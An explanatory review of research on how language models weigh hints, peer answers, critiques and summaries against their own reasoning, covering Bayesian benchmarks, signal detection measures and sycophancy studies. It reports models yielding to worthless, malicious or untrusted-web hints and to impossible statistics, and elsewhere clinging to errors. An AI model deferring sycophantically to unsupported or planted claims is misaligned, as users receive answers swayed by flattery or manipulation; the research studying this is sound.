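# How language models weigh external information against their own reasoning

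## What it means to weigh outside information well

A language model answers questions using what it learned in training and the text in its input, and the two can disagree. Suppose a model has reasoned its way to option A on a four-option multiple-choice question but, before giving its answer, reads in its input that another system chose B. The model could switch to B, keep A, or keep A with less confidence. The right response depends on how sure the model was of A, how often the other system is correct, and whether the two tend to make the same mistakes.

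Developers train reasoning models to write out their reasoning at length, in a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. One trained model can run as many copies at once, called instances. Each instance has its own context, which is all the text available to it when it answers, including the question, instructions, documents, and whatever it has written so far. Instances with the same weights (the numbers that training fixes) can answer differently because their contexts differ. A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and can state without help from the context. When the context contradicts that knowledge, researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

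The simplest form of outside information is a hint, a short statement in the prompt that some source favours a particular answer. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju et al., 2026) used hints of the form "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", and then replaced the professor with a friend or a dog. A hint contains no argument, so a model has only the source and its own view of the question to go on. A retrieved document or a search result usually has some content the model can check. A peer answer comes from another instance of the model, or from a different model, that worked on the same question. Conformity is when a model gives up its own earlier answer for the one that most of its peers chose.

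External summaries, another kind of outside information, are short accounts of work that the instance reading them did not produce in its present context. They have become routine in long tasks. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who build on Anthropic's models, describes compaction, in which a summary replaces a conversation that has grown too long (by default, past 150,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read). The summary condenses the user's messages, the model's own messages, tool results and even earlier summaries, and the guide calls it "lossy by design". Models can also write notes to a file and read them back in a later session. In both cases, an instance that reads the summary or notes gets conclusions without most of the work behind them, so it is in much the same position as the model with the note.

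### Four cases, and why one rate cannot cover them

A model defers when it replaces its own answer with one supplied from outside, and persists when it keeps its own answer despite contrary information. Neither is good or bad in itself, because its own answer and the outside one can each be right or wrong.

| | Outside claim is right | Outside claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Own answer is right** | The two agree, and there is nothing to change | Deference is a harmful flip; persistence keeps the right answer |
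| **Own answer is wrong** | Deference is a helpful flip; persistence keeps the error | The claim either repeats the model's error or offers a different one |

A helpful flip is a change from a wrong answer to a right one, and a harmful flip is the reverse. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) calls these beneficial and harmful revisions and gives each its own denominator. The harmful rate is the share of initially correct answers that end up wrong, and the beneficial rate is the share of initially wrong answers that end up correct. Separate denominators matter because a model that is usually right has few errors to repair and many correct answers to lose. The two rates are still not fully comparable because, as Qu and colleagues point out, the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder. A low beneficial rate may partly reflect that difficulty.

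A deference rate counts helpful and harmful switches together. Suppose a model's answers conflict with outside claims on 100 questions, and the claims are right on 50 and the model on the other 50. A model that switches at random half the time makes 25 helpful switches and 25 harmful ones on average, for no net gain. A model that switches on 45 of the questions where the claim is right and 5 of those where it is wrong has the same 50% deference rate, but it answers 40 more questions correctly than it would have without switching.

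Rates from real models are just as hard to interpret. In experiments by Qu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave up 95.5% of its correct answers when six simulated peers all named the same wrong option. When all six named the right option, it corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers. The model yielded almost as often when the peers were wrong as when they were right, so the high correction rate alone is not good evidence of an admirable openness to correction.

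A low rate of adopting others' positions is also hard to interpret, because a model could score well on sycophancy, the tendency to side with a user beyond what the evidence supports, by ignoring nearly everyone. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models adopted a position that conflicted with their own answer. When the user took that position, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%, so Opus 5 would do much better on a test of sycophancy. But when a source described as trustworthy took the position, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, even though doing so would have corrected an error on half of the questions. These rates combine right and wrong claims, so they can't settle which model is better calibrated.

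A model may change its answer simply because someone asked it again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 replays on eleven frontier models and matched each replay that contained a user's objection with a control that left the objection out. In one setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in 26% of the controls. A raw flip rate would have counted all of those changes as effects of pressure from the user.

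Evaluating updates also requires deciding what counts as a mistake. Labeling a flip helpful or harmful judges it by its outcome, which the model cannot know when it decides. Shapira and colleagues argue that an update should be judged by the support available at the time, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion is sometimes true. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) combines the two criteria. It defines "unsupported yielding" as leaving a correct answer after pushback that adds no information, and "rational updating" as correcting a wrong answer after relevant evidence arrives. Both definitions still need some account of how much change a given piece of support justifies.

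### The Bayesian standard

For simple questions, an account of how to weigh outside information well takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a question has K options, exactly one of which is right. A source names the right option with probability r, and otherwise picks uniformly at random among the K−1 wrong ones. Suppose the source names option B.

If B is right, the chance that the source would name B is r. If some other option is right, the chance that the source would name B is (1−r)/(K−1). The first chance divided by the second is

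(K−1)r / (1−r)

and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of B by this factor. (The odds of an answer with probability p are p/(1−p).) On a logarithmic scale multiplication becomes addition, so the log-odds of the named answer should move by

log( (K−1)r / (1−r) ).

The log-odds shift is the change in log(p/(1−p)) when outside information comes in, where p is the model's probability for B. The formula for the shift doesn't depend on how likely the model thought B was beforehand, so a source of given reliability should produce the same shift on every question. The other options lose probability to B but keep their proportions to one another. Guo and colleagues use the version for four options, log(3r/(1−r)), as their benchmark, where r is the source's reliability. The two small open models they tested against it responded far too weakly to changes in r.

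The model that arrived at A might assign probabilities of 0.6 to A, 0.2 to B, and 0.1 each to C and D. The odds of B are then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If a source that is right 70% of the time names B, those odds are multiplied by 3 × 0.7/0.3 = 7 and rise to 1.75, a probability of about 0.64. If the source is right only 40% of the time, the odds are multiplied by 3 × 0.4/0.6 = 2 and rise to 0.5, so A stays ahead.

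| Option | Before the note | After a 70% source names B | After a 40% source names B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its factor is 1 and its note should change nothing. If a source is right less than 25% of the time, a note naming B is evidence against B. At 10% reliability, the factor is one third, and the probability of B falls from 0.20 to about 0.08.

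The model should switch from A to B once the factor exceeds the ratio of A's probability to B's, here 0.6/0.2 = 3, which happens when r passes 50%. Had the model started with 0.9 for A and 0.05 for B, the ratio would have been 18 and the source would have needed to be right about 86% of the time. The 70% source should therefore change the model's answer in the first case but not in the second. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, similarly describe a flip as occurring only when the push from outside exceeds the margin by which the model favoured the truth. A flip rate depends on both the push and the margin, so a model with weak knowledge and a model that overreacts can have similar flip rates. The margin matters a good deal in practice. On moral vignettes, Huang and Zhang found that a mildly worded opposing opinion moved ten frontier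 models about 40 percentage points more on items where a model's own repeated answers were split than on items where they all agreed.

In the worked example, a perfect Bayesian would switch to B after hearing from the 70% source, even though A would be right in 27 of 100 such cases. So a model that weighs its sources perfectly still makes some harmful flips, and a harmful flip rate of zero would be a sign of stubbornness. Counting flips also misses some proper updates, such as when the 40% source lowers the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.50 without changing the answer.

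Detecting such updates requires measuring the model's own probabilities. Guo and colleagues put the same question to a model up to 500 times, with and without the hint, and count the final answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, read the probabilities directly from the model's output and rescale them so that confidence matches accuracy on a separate set of questions. One of their items asks whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The model picks 25.3 and is then told that another language model, which is right 70% of the time on such questions, chose 16.8. This should multiply the odds of 16.8 by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If the model gave 25.3 a probability of 0.75, it should lower that to 0.56 and keep its answer. If the other model had agreed, it should have raised the probability to 0.88.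 The two changes are the same size in log-odds, so agreement should count as much as disagreement.

### Telling good claims from bad ones

The Bayesian standard treats a claim as a bare report from a source of known reliability. Often a model can do better than that, because it knows something about the subject or because the claim arrives with an argument it can check. What matters then is discrimination: how much more often the model accepts correct outside claims than incorrect ones. The usual measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise:

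d′ = z(share of correct claims accepted) − z(share of incorrect claims accepted).

The function z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 at 50%, about 1.28 at 90% and about −1.28 at 10%.

A model that accepts 90% of correct claims and 80% of incorrect ones has a d′ of 1.28 − 0.84, or about 0.44. A second model that accepts 60% of correct claims and 10% of incorrect ones has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53. The first model gains less from outside claims, although it will seem more open to correction. If each model receives 100 correct claims when its own answer is wrong and 100 incorrect claims when its own answer is right, the first corrects 90 errors and introduces 80, while the second corrects 60 and introduces 10.

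Signal detection theory also measures overall readiness to accept claims, using the criterion c, which is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. It is about −1.06 for the first model and +0.51 for the second, where a positive value means reluctance. Sensitivity and criterion can vary independently. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a related decision, whether a model should call a tool. Two small open models had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples. The researchers could also shift a model's criterion, by altering its internal activations or by further training, with no significant change in its sensitivity. If the same holds for outside claims, a developer could make a model more reluctant to accept claims without making it better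 at telling which ones deserve acceptance.

A working report by the GitHub user jbarnes850, *Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?*, uses d′ to measure how well models distinguish valid critiques of their answers from invalid ones. Six small open models, with chain of thought turned off, answered questions and then read either a valid critique of a wrong answer or an invalid critique of a right one. The smallest, Qwen3.5 0.8B, revised its answer after 99.3% of the valid critiques and 82.0% of the invalid ones, for a d′ of 1.55. Gemma 4 26B-A4B revised after 63.7% of the valid critiques and 9.9% of the invalid ones, for a d′ of 1.64. By this measure, the two models discriminate about equally well, although Qwen revised far more often after both kinds of critique.

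That comparison is somewhat doubtful because the z function is very steep near 100%, and the 99.3% rests on three or four misses in 511 trials. With ten misses, the smaller model's d′ would have fallen to about 1.14. The score also depends on how much useful information the critiques contain. On the same questions and with the same model, jbarnes850 measured a d′ of 0.3 for template critiques that differed only in the answer letter and 1.2 for critiques with specific reasoning.

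Well-calibrated confidence is also no substitute for discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which answers are wrong. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) makes this point about models' confidence in their own answers, and it also applies to sources. If a source is right 70% of the time, a reader who gives all its claims the same weight treats it correctly on average but can't tell which claims belong to the wrong 30%. The Bayesian formula describes calibrated trust, which means giving a source the weight that its reliability and independence warrant. A model can add discrimination by examining the claim itself.

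### Where the standard stops

The formula assumes that the model accepts the stated figure for r, but a model may have reason to doubt it. Suppose the note describes its source as 70% reliable, and the model thinks there is a 50% chance that this is true and a 50% chance that the source is guessing, in which case the source would be right 25% of the time. The average is 47.5%, so the factor falls from 7 to about 2.7, and A stays narrowly ahead, at 0.45 to 0.40. A model that doubts a label can therefore be right to respond less than the label implies, so an experimenter can't assume that a weak response is an error. An agent that consults the same advisers repeatedly could avoid relying on labels. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) proposes a memory that estimates each adviser's chance of being right from its verified record on similar questions and from evidence in the content of its answer.

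The formula also assumes that the source's errors are independent of the model's own. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the prompt describes the adviser as a model trained on exactly the same dataset, so a careful reader has reason to expect shared mistakes. The extreme case is a source that is a copy of the model. If the model in the worked example would itself answer B in 20% of repeated runs, a note from one more run that answered B adds almost no information. Even with unrelated systems, wrong answers tend to cluster on the tempting options. Suppose the 70% source picks B in 60% of its errors, rather than the third expected if its errors were spread evenly. The factor then drops from 7 to about 3.9, and the final probability of B is 0.49 instead of 0.64.

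Researchers disagree about how current models depart from this standard. Some think models defer too easily, and some of the starkest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who found that small models move towards a hint even when they are told in the prompt that its source is worthless. Others think models hold on to their own errors, and Kumaran and colleagues found that a model changes its answer less often when it can see its earlier one. Shapira and colleagues are closest to a third view, that deference depends on the task and the evidence, since the models they tested followed a claim more often when it appeared better supported.

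## The view that models defer too easily

This view grew out of research on sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) linked sycophancy to the human preference data used in training, which can reward agreement over truth. Also in 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that misleading cues in a prompt can change a model's answer while its chain of thought never mentions them. The view has since expanded from users' opinions to outside claims of any kind, and the best evidence for it comes from cases where models defer to sources that deserve little or no weight.

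### How a hint moves the answer

Guo and colleagues tested three small open reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. For each model, they chose 800 questions and picked one option per question as the target, whether or not it was right. They balanced the selection so that the model's own probability of choosing the target was spread fairly evenly from 0 to 1. Qwen and Gemma answered each question 500 times without a hint and 500 times with each of three hints, in which a professor, a friend or a dog favoured the target. SmolLM3 answered each question 200 times per condition. The models wrote a chain of thought every time.

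All three hints raised the target's log-odds. The average increase was 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma for the dog's hint, and 3.86 and 3.42 for the professor's. The friend's hint had about the same effect as the dog's. Qwen's increase of 2.40 for the dog's hint multiplies the odds by 11, which by the Bayesian formula would be appropriate for a source that is right about 79% of the time. Its response to the professor's hint would be appropriate for a source that is right 94% of the time.

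Guo and colleagues describe these responses with a formula called an exponential tilt. Start with the model's probabilities for the four options when there is no hint. Multiply the target's probability by e^Δ, leave the other three alone, and rescale all four so that they add up to 1. This adds Δ to the target's log-odds and keeps the other options in proportion to one another. The shift has two parts:

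Δ = α(source) + η(question, target)

The first term, α, is the strength of the source, which doesn't vary by question. The second is the susceptibility of that question and target, and it is the same for every source. Susceptibility averages about zero, so α is the typical shift a source produces.

The model in the earlier example gave A a probability of 0.60, B 0.20, and C and D 0.10 each. If a dog favours B and the model shifts by Qwen's average amount, B rises to 0.73 and A falls to 0.20. If this question and target are one unit less susceptible than average, the shift is 1.40 and B rises only to 0.50.

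The formula fits the data closely. The average shift was about the same whether the model initially gave the target a probability of 10% or 90%. Fitting a separate shift for each hint removed 95–99% of the mismatch between the hinted and unhinted answers, and using one susceptibility for all three sources was almost as good. Guo and colleagues could predict how a model would respond to one source from its responses to the other two, with errors roughly a quarter to a third as large as those from a formula that ignored susceptibility. So if a hint from the dog sways a model on some question, a hint from the professor probably will too.

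Bayes' rule also calls for an exponential tilt, so the form of the models' response is reasonable. The variation between questions could be reasonable too, since a professor knows more about some subjects than others. The argument that the models defer too easily depends on the size of the shift.

### Sources that the prompt calls worthless

It's hard to say exactly how much weight a professor's opinion deserves, so Guo and colleagues ran another test in which the prompt stated the source's accuracy. The prompts for Qwen and Gemma said that an independent predictor had named the target. They also gave the probability that the predictor was correct and said that it otherwise chose evenly among the wrong options. The researchers tested each model on 200 questions at nine levels of accuracy, seven of which appear below.

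| Stated accuracy | Shift that Bayes' rule calls for | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 100% | +∞ | +4.41 | +2.10 |

Raising the predictor's accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but it increased by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. When the predictor's accuracy was at chance, its prediction carried no information, yet Qwen responded as if the predictor were right 83% of the time. A predictor with 0% accuracy is always wrong, so its prediction rules out the target. Qwen still chose the target 79% of the time after reading that prediction, up from 49% without it.

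A model may have reason to doubt a predictor's stated accuracy, but it would need very strong doubts to justify treating a prediction as good evidence when the predictor is said to be never right. The models in the table didn't always defer too much, though. Qwen's response to the 95% predictor was almost exactly right, and Gemma's was less than half of what it should have been. Gemma gave bad sources too much weight and good sources too little, so making it more sceptical of every source would fix the first error and worsen the second.

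The models did move away from an option when the hint rejected it outright. When the hint said that the professor thought the answer was not the target, the target's log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Describing the source as hostile greatly weakened the hint's influence. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the target's log-odds by only about 0.44 in both models, far less than the dog's hint did, and lowered them on some questions. The average effect still should not have been positive.

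Warnings had a similar partial effect. Guo and colleagues placed the professor and dog hints in a mock web page excerpt, and in some runs they told the model that the excerpt was untrusted and not to rely on the suggested answer. Nearly all the targets in this test were wrong. The warning reduced the shifts by 1 to 2 units, but shifts of about 1.0 to 2.1 units remained.

Deferring too easily is a security problem, and an attacker could use harmless hints to find the questions on which a model is most easily swayed. From the questions where the hint pointed to a wrong answer, the researchers selected the 20% on which Qwen had responded most to the friend's hint. On those questions, the malicious hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 19 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a random selection.

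### Reward for following hints

Guo and colleagues propose that the models learned this behaviour from training that rewarded them for following hints. In reinforcement learning, developers often reward a model for certain outputs and penalise it for moving too far from the starting model. If choosing the hinted option earns a reward R and the penalty has weight β, the optimal model adds R/β to the log-odds of that option on every question, which is an exponential tilt.

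That result compares the model before and after training, on the same hinted prompt. The experiments compared prompts with and without a hint, after training. To connect the two, the researchers split the measured shift into three parts:

Δ = A + B − C

A is the hint's effect before training. B is how much training changed the target's log-odds with the hint present, and C is how much it changed them without the hint. C matters because training on hinted questions can also change a model's answers to questions without hints.

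The researchers trained a tiny transformer on 800 artificial questions because they had no access to the intermediate versions of Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM3 needed to measure these parts. The transformer first learned to use a strong source, which was right about 47.5% of the time, and a weak source, which carried no information. The researchers then rewarded it equally for following either one. Afterwards it moved substantially towards the weak source's suggestions, though still further towards the strong source's. Its answers to questions without hints also drifted, which explained much of the susceptibility common to both sources.

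The experiment shows that a reward for following hints can produce the pattern in a small network, but not that the three language models acquired it that way. The design made part of the result very likely, because the researchers rewarded the network for following hints that carried no information about the right answer. They also chose which stage of training to analyse partly because its curves looked like those of the language models. In ordinary training, following a hint would presumably earn reward only if hints tended to be right or if human raters liked agreement. Nobody has measured how often either was true for these models.

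### Convincing methods and impossible numbers

Models with 2 to 3 billion parameters are tiny by current standards. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested much more capable ones: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, then had to give a single estimate of its own. The quantity was a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of a disease.

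The researchers varied how one source, an analyst, presented an estimate. Sometimes the analyst gave only a number, and sometimes the analyst also gave a plausible method with valid statistics. In another version the method was the same but the statistics were impossible. For example, the analyst reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 customer accounts, when a sample of that size should give roughly 73.3% to 76.7%.

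Pradhan and Goley scored the analyst's influence on a scale from 0 (the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources) to 1 (it matched the analyst's). When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding a plausible method and valid statistics to a bare claim raised the score by about 0.45. Impossible statistics influenced the models nearly as much as valid ones, scoring 0.67 against 0.68 in Opus 4.5 and 0.48 against 0.58 in GPT-5.4. Yet Opus 4.5 identified the impossible interval every time when the researchers showed it the retention claim alone and asked for a statistical review.

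The models often deferred to the analyst even when they noticed the problem. In the retention chats, Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in 15% of its chains of thought, and in 65% of those cases it endorsed the analyst anyway. In one response, Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspiciously tight" but still decided to give the analyst significant weight.

These results vary by scenario. In the advertising scenario, no model found the flaw in more than 23% of its reviews, even when it saw the claim alone, so the models may have trusted the claim because they didn't know enough to spot the flaw. In the retention scenario, where the flaw is easiest to see, the best models discounted the claim somewhat. Pradhan and Goley also calculated how much of the sources' total influence on the estimate came from the analyst. For Opus 4.5, the analyst's share was 72% with valid statistics, 60% with impossible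 ones and 60% with none. Citing impossible statistics therefore gave the analyst the same share as citing none.

The best evidence for the view is the disease scenario, in which the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97, higher than such data could plausibly support. Opus 4.5 found the flaw in 96% of its reviews, but in the chat the analyst's share of influence was 84% with the implausible correlation and 75% with a valid one.

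A rigorous-looking claim had the most influence when no other source supported it. A lone analyst's claim had little influence when it was stated without support or with irrelevant technical jargon, but a claim presented with a plausible method outweighed the agreement of the other sources. In Qwen3 32B, the claim's presentation had little effect on the answer once most of the other sources agreed with the analyst. Disclosing that a source had a conflict of interest changed the influence score by only about 0.02.

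Telling models to be careful did not reliably help. A general request to evaluate the sources critically had almost no effect. A checklist of the exact statistical checks lowered Opus 4.5's score by 0.39 for impossible statistics, but also by 0.18 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which seems too harsh on some of the models. In GPT-5.4, the checklist lowered the score by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones, so it did help the model distinguish between them. In Qwen3 32B, it raised both scores. The researchers acknowledge that such a checklist is also unrealistic, because whoever writes it has to know in advance what will be wrong.

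### Correct working with a wrong last line

A model that receives someone's full working can check the conclusion against the steps. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested whether models do this by giving them school maths problems with worked solutions that were correct until the last line, which stated a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-3B repeated the wrong answer in 63% of cases, Mistral-7B in 98%, and Qwen 2.5-7B in all 200.

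Qwen 2.5-3B could often work out the answer from the steps of a worked solution. When Garcia removed the last line, which stated the answer, the model got 58% of the problems right, against 6% when it saw only the question and had to answer at once. But when the same steps ended in a wrong answer, the model gave that answer 87% of the time. When faulty steps ended in the correct answer, it was right 95% of the time. Even when the model had written the steps itself, it followed a wrong last line in 69% of cases.

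Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer in 59% of cases when it was the last line of the solution, but in only 2% when Garcia moved it to a header above the question. A wrong answer in the context therefore rarely misled the model when correct working followed it.

Larger versions of Qwen 2.5 did much better. On the same problems, the 7B version followed 59% of the wrong last lines, the 14B version 6%, and the 32B version 1%. Size isn't the only factor, because two other models with 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, followed the wrong line in 30% and 48% of cases. Garcia tested no model larger than 32B.

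### Trust or obedience

Both the hint experiments and the last-line test may partly measure obedience. A model shown a finished solution may treat its task as reporting that solution's answer, and a model given a hint may treat the hinted option as the one the user wants. Some of the chains of thought that Guo and colleagues reproduce fit this reading. After the malicious hint, one Gemma response included the words "I must adhere to the instruction", and one Qwen response referred to the hint as "an instruction to me". Because the researchers selected these examples, the examples show that this misreading happens but not how often.

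The distinction matters because a model that trusts the dog needs to learn to judge evidence, while one that treats the dog's opinion as an order needs to learn which parts of its context carry authority. Simple obedience to the user can't explain the result with the web page, because the user told the model not to rely on the excerpt and it still moved towards the suggested answer. But a model that can't tell the user's instructions from quoted text might do that. Instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow requests, isn't the main cause of the last-line effect, since Garcia found that a version of Qwen 2.5-7B without it followed the wrong line 90% of the time.

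The hint study is also limited to multiple-choice questions, where the model can adopt a suggestion by changing one letter. Guo and colleagues leave open whether large models respond in the same way. Claude Opus 5 adopted claims from a trustworthy source at a low rate, which is a reason to doubt that all large models do. Later sections cover hint-following in frontier models and the influence of peer majorities.

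Some evidence comes from tests that aren't multiple choice. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests models on statics, the branch of mechanics that deals with structures at rest. Each model received a student's correct solution and a message from the student insisting that it was wrong. Some models rejected correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves. The models differed more in their resistance to the student than in their accuracy on the problems. The raw failure counts exaggerate the sycophancy of weaker models, since a model that can't solve a problem may reject the solution for reasons other than deference.

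The student in that test is always mistaken, so a model that always ignored students would get a perfect score. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) similarly criticizes research on pushback, which mostly counts the correct answers models abandon and ignores the errors they fix. Such studies can show that models defer when they shouldn't, but not that they would do better by deferring less. The stated-accuracy test avoids this problem because its targets include both right and wrong options, and it applies the Bayesian standard to each.

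### Training models to resist and to accept

A natural remedy is to train models on misleading suggestions until they stop following them. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes one way to do this. The researchers took ordinary questions, added a statement that the user preferred a particular wrong answer, and trained the model to respond as it had to the question alone. They then measured how often the model chose users' suggested answers and how accurately it answered questions without suggestions.

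In this training data, the user's suggestion is never right. A model that learns to ignore suggestions completely has a log-odds shift of zero for every source. By the Bayesian standard, a shift of zero is correct only for a source that does no better than chance. A model could also do well in training by avoiding whatever option the user names. Neither of the two measurements alone would show whether the model still accepts good suggestions.

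*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested whether models trained against sycophancy still accept correct suggestions. A simulated user tentatively offered the right answer to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data accepted it only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. A higher rate is better only if the model also rejects wrong suggestions. Models trained with SMART, the paper's own reinforcement learning method, accepted the right answer 64.8% to 79.6% of the time and were also less sycophantic.

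*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) was the main earlier attempt to get models to do both. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared training models to resist wrong answers, training them to accept right ones, and a mixture of the two, which they call persuasion-balanced training. They tested the models on equal numbers of cases where persuasion would help and where it would hurt. Training only on resistance improved resistance but destroyed the models' ability to accept correct answers. Training only on acceptance generally had the opposite effect. The mixture gave the best overall accuracy.

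A mixture would help because a model trained only on wrong suggestions can succeed by ignoring them all, without judging any. When some suggestions are right, always ignoring or always accepting them fails, so the model has to use what it knows about the question. Balanced training also helped when Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired Llama 3.1 70B with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Without it, the team's accuracy depended on which model went first. Training on resistance or acceptance alone didn't solve this, but with balanced training the team did well in either order.

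Later work suggests that models' ability to resist empty pushback is hard to separate from their ability to respond to real evidence. In the experiments of *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, models that adopted users' claims more often also adopted reliable sources' claims more often. Simple measures against sycophancy, including prompts that mentioned only the user, tended to move both rates in the same direction. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* found a trade-off between the two abilities even when researchers optimised for both. Inside the models, the two behaviours relied on overlapping neurons and attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text). Adjusting the models' internal activations to separate the behaviours brought modest gains on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, and these varied by model.

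## The view that models hold on to their own errors

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it reject good corrections. Some researchers think many models reject good corrections even without such training. In their view, a model that has settled on a wrong answer tends to keep it, even when given the right one.

Early evidence came from *RefuteBench* (2024), which gave chat models feedback that contradicted their answers and checked whether they applied it. On question answering, Mistral-7B-Instruct accepted only 8% of the feedback. ChatGPT sometimes accepted a correction to a translation and then went back to its old version. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were more flexible.

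*Feedback Friction* (2025) tested whether models correct their errors when given nearly perfect feedback, since a model can have good reason to reject feedback that might be wrong. One model tried to solve a problem, a second model with access to near-complete correct answers wrote targeted feedback, and the first model tried again. Errors remained after repeated rounds, and *Feedback Friction* attributes most of them to the first model's resistance to feedback rather than to poor feedback.

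Feedback still helps a great deal. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed 70% of the problems in a set of realistic responses on its own and 89% with feedback. A small model gained more, going from 26% to 53%.

Newer models also keep answers that later information has overturned. *DERELAB* (2026) tests defeasible reasoning, in which new facts can make a sensible conclusion wrong. For example, a bird probably flies, but not if it turns out to be a penguin. In conversations where the correct answer changed, GPT-5.1 kept its original answer 43% of the time when reasoning from default rules, but only 5% of the time when reasoning about inherited properties. Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, kept its original answer 64% of the time when reasoning about inherited properties.

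### A correct solution in the middle of the reasoning

In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) gave reasoning models the whole solution to problems from AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. Two of the models, Llama 70B and Qwen 7B, had learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. The third, DeepScaleR 1.5B, was trained with reinforcement learning.

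Each model first worked on a problem in the normal way. The researchers then split its chain of thought into thoughts at the words "Wait" and "Alternatively". They cut the chain after the first thought, added the correct solution with its working and answer, and let the model continue. They repeated this after each later thought, and also tried putting the solution before any of the model's own reasoning. They introduced the solution with "Alternatively", or with "Okay, so" when it came first, so that it would look like the model's own writing.

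All the models kept writing, often at great length, instead of adopting the solution and finishing, and they frequently expressed doubt about the solution or discarded it. In one example, DeepScaleR almost always ended with a wrong answer. On the last problem of the second exam, none of the models confidently reached the right answer, 315. One wrote that 315 "might be correct", "given the time I have", nearly 3,000 tokens after the solution had appeared.

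The researchers saw only two cases in which a model began to accept the solution consistently. In the one they describe, this happened after the model had produced 17 thoughts of its own, and from then on it finished much sooner.

This is a short, preliminary paper on a few open models and one benchmark, and it doesn't report how often the models rejected the solutions overall. Its main measure, the number of tokens written after the solution, doesn't distinguish rejecting a solution from checking it. A model that writes 2,000 tokens checking a competition solution and then accepts it has done nothing wrong. The models would probably have written some of the extra tokens anyway. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) looked for the step at which a correct answer first appears in ordinary chains of thought. In over half of the samples, models including DeepScaleR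 wrote a significant number of ineffective steps.

The way the solution was inserted is a bigger problem, because nothing marked the text as external. In these chains, "Alternatively" usually introduces an idea that the model will try and may well drop, so some doubt was appropriate. The experiment therefore shows how models treat a correct passage that looks like part of their own reasoning. They might treat it differently if it came from a colleague, although *Feedback Friction* suggests that they would still resist it somewhat.

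### Wrong beliefs in visual puzzles

An agent that operates a computer receives outside information every time the screen changes, and a new screenshot can contradict what the agent had assumed. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai et al., 2026) tested models on 125 interactive visual puzzles that had to be solved by clicking and dragging. Humans solved 94.1% of the puzzles, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%.

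The researchers examined 293 failed attempts by three models whose full reasoning they could read (Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B) and identified the wrong belief that caused each failure, such as a misreading of the screen. In 68% of the attempts, this belief appeared within the first two steps. By then the median attempt was only 18% of the way through its reasoning.

| What happened to the wrong belief | Share of the 293 failed attempts |
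|---|---|
| The model questioned it at least once | 89.4% |
| The model worked out the correct solution | 19.8% |
| The model gave up the wrong belief | 7.5% |
| The model ended with the correct belief | 6.5% |

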